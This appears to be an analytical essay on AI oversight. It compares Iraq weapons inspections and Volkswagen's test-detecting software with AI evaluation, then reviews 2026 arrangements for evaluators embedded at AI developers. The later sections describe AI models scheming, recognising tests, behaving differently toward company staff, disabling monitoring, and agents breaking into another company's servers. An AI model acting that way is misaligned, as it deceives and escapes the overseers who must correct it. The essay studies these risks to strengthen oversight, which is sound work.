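After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. Inspectors destroyed large quantities of weapons before they left in 1998. When they returned in November 2002, a new resolution required Iraq to cooperate immediately, unconditionally and actively. Iraq had to hand over any remaining weapons or produce evidence that none were left.

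The UN inspectors in Iraq had broad access to places but much less to people. Blix (2003), who led them, reported in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* that Iraq had let them into every site they wanted to see. By mid-February they had made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice (Blix, 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). But several Iraqis refused to be interviewed unless an official was present or they could record the conversation, and only three had agreed to the inspectors' terms.

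Iraq's documents caused the most trouble. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an air force document recorded only 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix called this material "unaccounted for" and warned the Council not to conclude that it existed, but said it might. But on 5 February Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Council that Iraq had a stockpile.

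After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned Iraqi officials. Readers can check both accounts against the group's 2004 report.

| | The inspectors, January and February 2003 | The American government, February 2003 | The Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | About 1,000 tonnes of agent unaccounted for, which might or might not exist | A stockpile of 100 to 500 tons, as a conservative estimate | No stockpile, only a few old, abandoned munitions; Iraq had secretly destroyed the rest in 1991 |
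| Biological weapons | Strong indications that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and kept some after 1991; it might still exist | Iraq had biological weapons and could quickly make more | No stockpile; Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, without full records |
| Missiles | The Al Samoud 2 could exceed the 150-kilometre limit; questions remained about older Scuds | Iraq was hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles | The Al Samoud 2 broke the limit; no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scuds |

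The inspectors were right about the violation they could measure, and they were more careful than the Americans about the rest. But they weren't entirely neutral. Blix spoke of strong indications that Iraq had kept anthrax and said that finding the missing evidence was Iraq's job, not the inspectors'. RFE/RL (2003), a broadcaster funded by the American government, reported that American officials seized on the January report to support their case. Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that the inspectors left on 18 March and the war began the next day.

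Governments had treated the gaps in Iraq's records as something only a state with hidden weapons would leave. Suppose an analyst begins with even odds that Iraq has such weapons and thinks an armed Iraq would leave gaps like these 95% of the time. The gaps then raise the probability of hidden weapons to about 90% if a disarmed Iraq would leave them only 10% of the time, but to just 54% or so if it would leave them 80% of the time.

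The higher figure was closer to the truth, because Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and kept poor records. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had them. According to the Iraq Survey Group, scientists who had dumped deactivated anthrax near one of his palaces were too afraid to admit it. Few outsiders would have guessed that reason for an incomplete declaration.

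If Iraq had 1,000 plausible hiding places and inspectors visited 300 at random, they would have had a 70% chance of missing weapons stored at one place, but less than a 3% chance of missing all the weapons if they were spread over ten. The empty sites were therefore evidence against a large, scattered arsenal, though not against a small one.

An AI developer that cannot account for missing logs resembles Iraq in some ways. A regulator may reasonably refuse to approve its model, but would be wrong to announce that the missing logs showed sabotage. Delaying a release also does far less damage than a mistaken war, and a regulator can lift the delay when better evidence arrives. AI regulators can also require developers to keep records from the start, whereas by 2003 Iraq could no longer create reliable records of what it had poured into the ground in 1991.

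### Volkswagen's diesel cars

For years, American regulators used laboratory tests to approve Volkswagen's diesel cars. In these tests, a car runs on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. The schedule was public, and the regulators did not inspect the full engine software.

Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected emissions tests. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the car turned its pollution controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

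Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They drove three diesel cars with portable instruments connected to the exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed the researchers' laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so it was less likely that the instruments or the routes had caused the high readings.

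These measurements showed that the cars polluted too much, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again in 2015 and found that the update had done little. The regulators then said they would not approve the next year's diesel models until Volkswagen explained the results, and the company admitted that it had installed software that recognised emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Computer scientists later located the test-recognising code, but by then they knew what to look for.

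A large gap between a car's emissions in the laboratory and on the road does not prove fraud. Another study for the same council in 2014 found that modern diesel cars from several makers emitted on average about seven times the European limit in normal driving. Manufacturers could design cars to do well on the test, or reduce their pollution controls in cold weather, without using software like Volkswagen's.

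Regulators responded by making tests harder to predict and closer to normal use. Within days of exposing Volkswagen, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions it would not announce in advance. In 2017 the European Union added a road test, which it had been preparing before the scandal. At first the rules allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and from 2020 about 1.4 times. Carmakers also had to give the authorities more information about when their software reduced pollution controls. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to order its own checks of cars on the market and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car.

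AI evaluators can copy the unannounced tests more easily than the road test. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but only the developer can see how a model behaves with all its customers or inside the company. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI has done, comes closest to a road test. Some dangers are also too rare or too serious for evaluators to wait for them to appear in normal use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, but a model may learn to recognise them without anyone at the company intending it, so an honest developer could have the same problem and not know about it.

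### Where the cases agree and where they conflict

Huawei's reviewers read code that might not have been running in the networks, and the emissions laboratories tested cars that behaved differently on the road. Both groups needed evidence that what they examined matched what people used. Spending more time on the same code or repeating the same test would not have provided that evidence. An AI evaluator with limited time should probably check that the model being tested matches the one people use before asking for deeper access.

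Volkswagen and Iraq both failed to explain the evidence against them. Suspicion of Volkswagen was justified, but suspicion of Iraq led governments to believe in weapons that did not exist. Volkswagen's excess emissions had been measured and other people could reproduce the result, whereas the evidence against Iraq was largely missing records and disputed intelligence. An unexplained harmful result therefore deserves much more weight than an unexplained gap in the records.

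The same two cases show that placing the burden on the inspected party works only if that party can supply what is asked for. Volkswagen knew the explanation and could end the deadlock by giving it. Iraq may have had no documents that would have satisfied the Council, in which case more pressure could not have produced them. Before making approval depend on a piece of evidence, a regulator should ask whether an honest developer could supply it.

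Other fields offer conflicting lessons about how much inspectors should reveal about their tests in advance. Volkswagen's fraud supports using tests that the company cannot predict, but a country will not let inspectors near a warhead until it knows exactly what their device measures. AI developers have a similar reason to want to approve in advance any test that reaches their weights. Random selection can partly resolve this conflict. The developer can approve the instruments and the kinds of result that may leave the building, while the evaluator chooses, without warning, which model version, logs and day to examine.

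## Does placing evaluators inside the company solve the problem?

Evaluators can inspect any model version or log without warning only if the developer gives them access to all versions and logs. The most direct way to provide this access is embedding, in which evaluators work inside the company while it is still training its models, with access close to an employee's. Several developers promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators. By December, Anthropic had let in a team from METR, and OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four organisations.

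### What tests of a finished model miss

Testers who receive only the final version of a model may be too late to catch problems that arise during development. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo Research argues that a test of the final version could not have caught it. Testing a model also reveals little about the company around it, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, weakens such tests further.

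Evaluators might learn more from versions of a model from earlier in training, according to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). A scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, escapes detection only if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Halfway through training, the model might still scheme clumsily. It might, for example, write about gaming its training in 5% of replies at that point, but in only one in 10,000 by the end. An evaluator who read 1,000 replies from the final version would then have less than a 10% chance of seeing an example, while 100 replies from the earlier version would almost certainly include one. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming really is easier to detect during training, and nobody has yet seen scheming emerge outside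 an experiment.

Apollo wants evaluators to examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data and rewards, and the developer's record of its decisions. The record matters because developers keep correcting a model when something looks wrong. Suppose each correction has a 70% chance of removing a fault, a 10% chance of hiding it and a 20% chance of leaving it visible. A developer who keeps correcting until the fault disappears from view will end up with a hidden fault one time in eight. An evaluator who sees only the final model would not know there had been a fault. Evaluators would still have trouble interpreting the record, because nobody knows how much correction of this kind is too much.

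Developers already do some of this work. Apollo thinks they concentrate on faults that spoil the product and have little commercial reason to search for well-hidden ones. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to carry out these assessments, but its point about incentives is plausible. Evaluators could also work during training, which would avoid the release delays that late tests can cause.

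### The pledges and the first agreements

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for his company that day. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That promise is looser than Amodei's, since a company could keep it by hiring an auditor who works entirely off-site.

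Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code.

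On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. METR does not charge for its evaluations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can risk displeasing Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can require redactions.

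OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI intends to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR would set its own priorities within that run and could sample intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will analyse them during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. The fourth partner is Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory.

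### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the day Anthropic named Accenture, lists five conditions for making embedded evaluation credible. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, who have a professional stake in the terms.

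| The Forum's condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, and no payment depends on their findings | METR takes no payment for evaluations; Accenture is a major customer | METR takes no payment for evaluations; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several organisations with different expertise | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
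| Evaluators publish their findings, and the developer may remove only critical secrets | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence |
| Evaluators are safe from retaliation and keep their funding after an unflattering finding | METR has its own funds; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR has its own funds; Apollo's pilot ends after four months |
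| Access equal to that of senior staff who assess the same risks | "Employee-like" access for METR | Selected resources for each assessment |

Accenture meets the first condition least well. It is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but if it judged Claude harshly, it would be criticizing a tool that its own staff use and that it may recommend to clients. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator with no such ties could repeat a sample of Accenture's tests.

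The Forum's access condition is more precise than Amodei's pledge of "employee-like" access, which is ambiguous because employees of an AI company do not all see the same things. The Forum asks for access to the systems, data and rooms open to the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, along with private conversations with relevant employees. It makes exceptions for the data of customers and other outsiders.

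### The charge that OpenAI fell short

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes the access as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and says it chose them to suit each evaluation. The long list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But OpenAI does not mention Altman's stronger pledge in the announcement, and Mowshowitz fears that the company is retreating from it.

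He is right about the wording, because "some" resources for a fixed project are not employee-level access. OpenAI can reply that this is a first phase and that an evaluator with a defined question does not need all of the company's confidential information. The danger of limited access depends on who sets the limits and how. If one in ten training runs has a serious fault and the developer knows which one, it can steer evaluators to the other nine. OpenAI has picked the run for METR by size, which leaves it less room to steer the evaluation this way.

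Apollo's publication terms also restrict what it can report. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects the company from the publication of rumours, but gives it some control over testimony that might contradict its account. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. It calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the pilot.

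### Testing the developer's own claims

Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer states its safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The OpenAI pilot will examine Apollo's four claims, which concern subversion during training, testing and internal use, and whether overseers would notice it.

This design gives a small team a manageable task. Six people working for four months have roughly 3,800 hours, about 16 times as many as the blue team had in the sandbagging game, but Apollo must examine the training, testing and internal use of far larger models. The design also makes the answers easier to interpret, since evaluators can report that a claim is false, that the evidence supports it or that they could not assess it.

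Some claims are harder to settle than others. A single transcript of a model disabling its own monitoring would refute the claim that subversion never occurred during internal use, but verifying that claim would take a search of nearly all the records and some assurance that they are complete. Evaluators who check only the developer's claims may also overlook a danger that the developer left out, so they should be free to add their own.

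Apollo warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The agreements mostly cover access and publication. A developer could give findings more influence by promising in advance to halt training if a safety claim proves false, and to resume only after fixing the problem.

### Can evaluators inside the company stay independent?

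Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank cannot normally send its supervisors away, because the law gives them the right to be there. METR does not depend on Anthropic for money, but it does depend on Anthropic for access, including free use of its models.

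Public terms partly protect METR. Since Anthropic has announced the arrangement, people would notice if it ended, and a contract could let METR publish its reasons for leaving. But neither would give METR access after the arrangement ended. That would take a legal right of access, such as the European Commission now has, and Amodei wants governments to require other companies to admit evaluators.

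Evaluators' friendships with company staff may be harder to regulate than their financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls giving auditors desks beside company staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that auditors will find it difficult to criticise people they drink with on Fridays.

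But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none, so evaluators cannot avoid the problem by staying away. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and evaluators could extend such a rule to partners and close friends. They could also rotate staff and have the draft reviewed by colleagues who never enter the building. Huawei's reviewers in Britain were on the company's payroll and still exposed serious defects, though a board led by a senior intelligence official oversaw their work.

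Such precautions require people, and evaluators are scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since nobody can audit work they do not understand. By that standard, six people are too few to audit Anthropic. METR is also one of OpenAI's four partners, so a mistake in its methods could affect judgements of both companies. Apollo sees an advantage in developers sharing evaluators, who can build up expertise on scheming that no single developer needs for its products. The Accenture money may enlarge the field in time, but until then a small team will do better to check a few important claims than to attempt a general inspection.

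### Access is not yet evidence

Better contracts do not solve the problem named in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). When Anthropic searched for security incidents, its first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Six evaluators each reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 60 years to read them all. They would have to rely on an AI model for most of the reading, as Anthropic did, and would then need to measure how often that model misses something.

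Testing from an employee's account may also change how a model behaves. Transluce reported in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but answers to people presented as AI laboratory employees tended to be more cautious. The written reasoning of newer models no longer includes any mention that they have recognised the person. This is another reason to repeat some tests from ordinary customer accounts. Embedded evaluators can also compare the results with records of real use.

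Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second evaluator cannot check an impression that the first formed from conversations and dashboards nobody else can see. The AI Evaluator Forum wants several organisations to work inside each company and to disclose where they disagree, which would at least show how much a conclusion depends on who reached it.

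### What insiders had reported by December 2026

The fullest published results come from METR's work at Anthropic, which began on 12 August, a month before the pledges, and ended on 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, saw internal training measurements and interviewed researchers. It got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. In that respect it had less than black-box access, which lets evaluators query a model.

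METR still received valuable information. It learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Companies don't have to announce this date, which shows how long a model was in use internally before its public release. The work also led to METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That view was less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own conclusion, which is some evidence that Anthropic had not captured its evaluator.

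The same work raised questions that Anthropic itself could not answer. METR judged that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in the company's pace of improvement. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. But the 80% was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people who work faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

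Apollo's pilot will run until about March 2027 if it began when Apollo announced it. The vulnerabilities that METR announced in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems were found in shorter projects. One METR employee tested Anthropic's systems for three weeks, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later each assigned one person to test OpenAI's for three weeks. An outsider who could only query the models could not have run these tests, so they are good evidence that access to a company's systems can reveal faults its staff have missed.

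### Which evidence is still missing?

Placing evaluators inside the company helps most when evidence exists but outsiders cannot see it. An evaluator inside the company can find out whether a test took place, read the result, compare the tested model with the one in use and question the people who trained it. The evaluator can also check a developer's statement that training put no pressure on the chain of thought against the training records, if the agreement covers them.

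Placing evaluators inside the company helps much less if nobody kept records of the training. An evaluator who arrives in October cannot watch a training run that finished in June, and the developer may have deleted early versions of the model or never written down why it changed the training data. Embedded evaluators can prevent such gaps by asking the developer, from their first day, to save these records.

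Some evidence is missing because the developer never measured what was needed, or measured it badly. METR (2026) had access to non-public material but still could not treat Anthropic's survey of 16 employees as proof of a very low risk. An embedded evaluator can propose a better study. For example, Anthropic could measure how much AI speeds up research by randomly assigning some projects to work without its newest model for a month. Such a study would slow the company in a race with its rivals, and none of the published terms obliges a developer to run an experiment at an evaluator's request.
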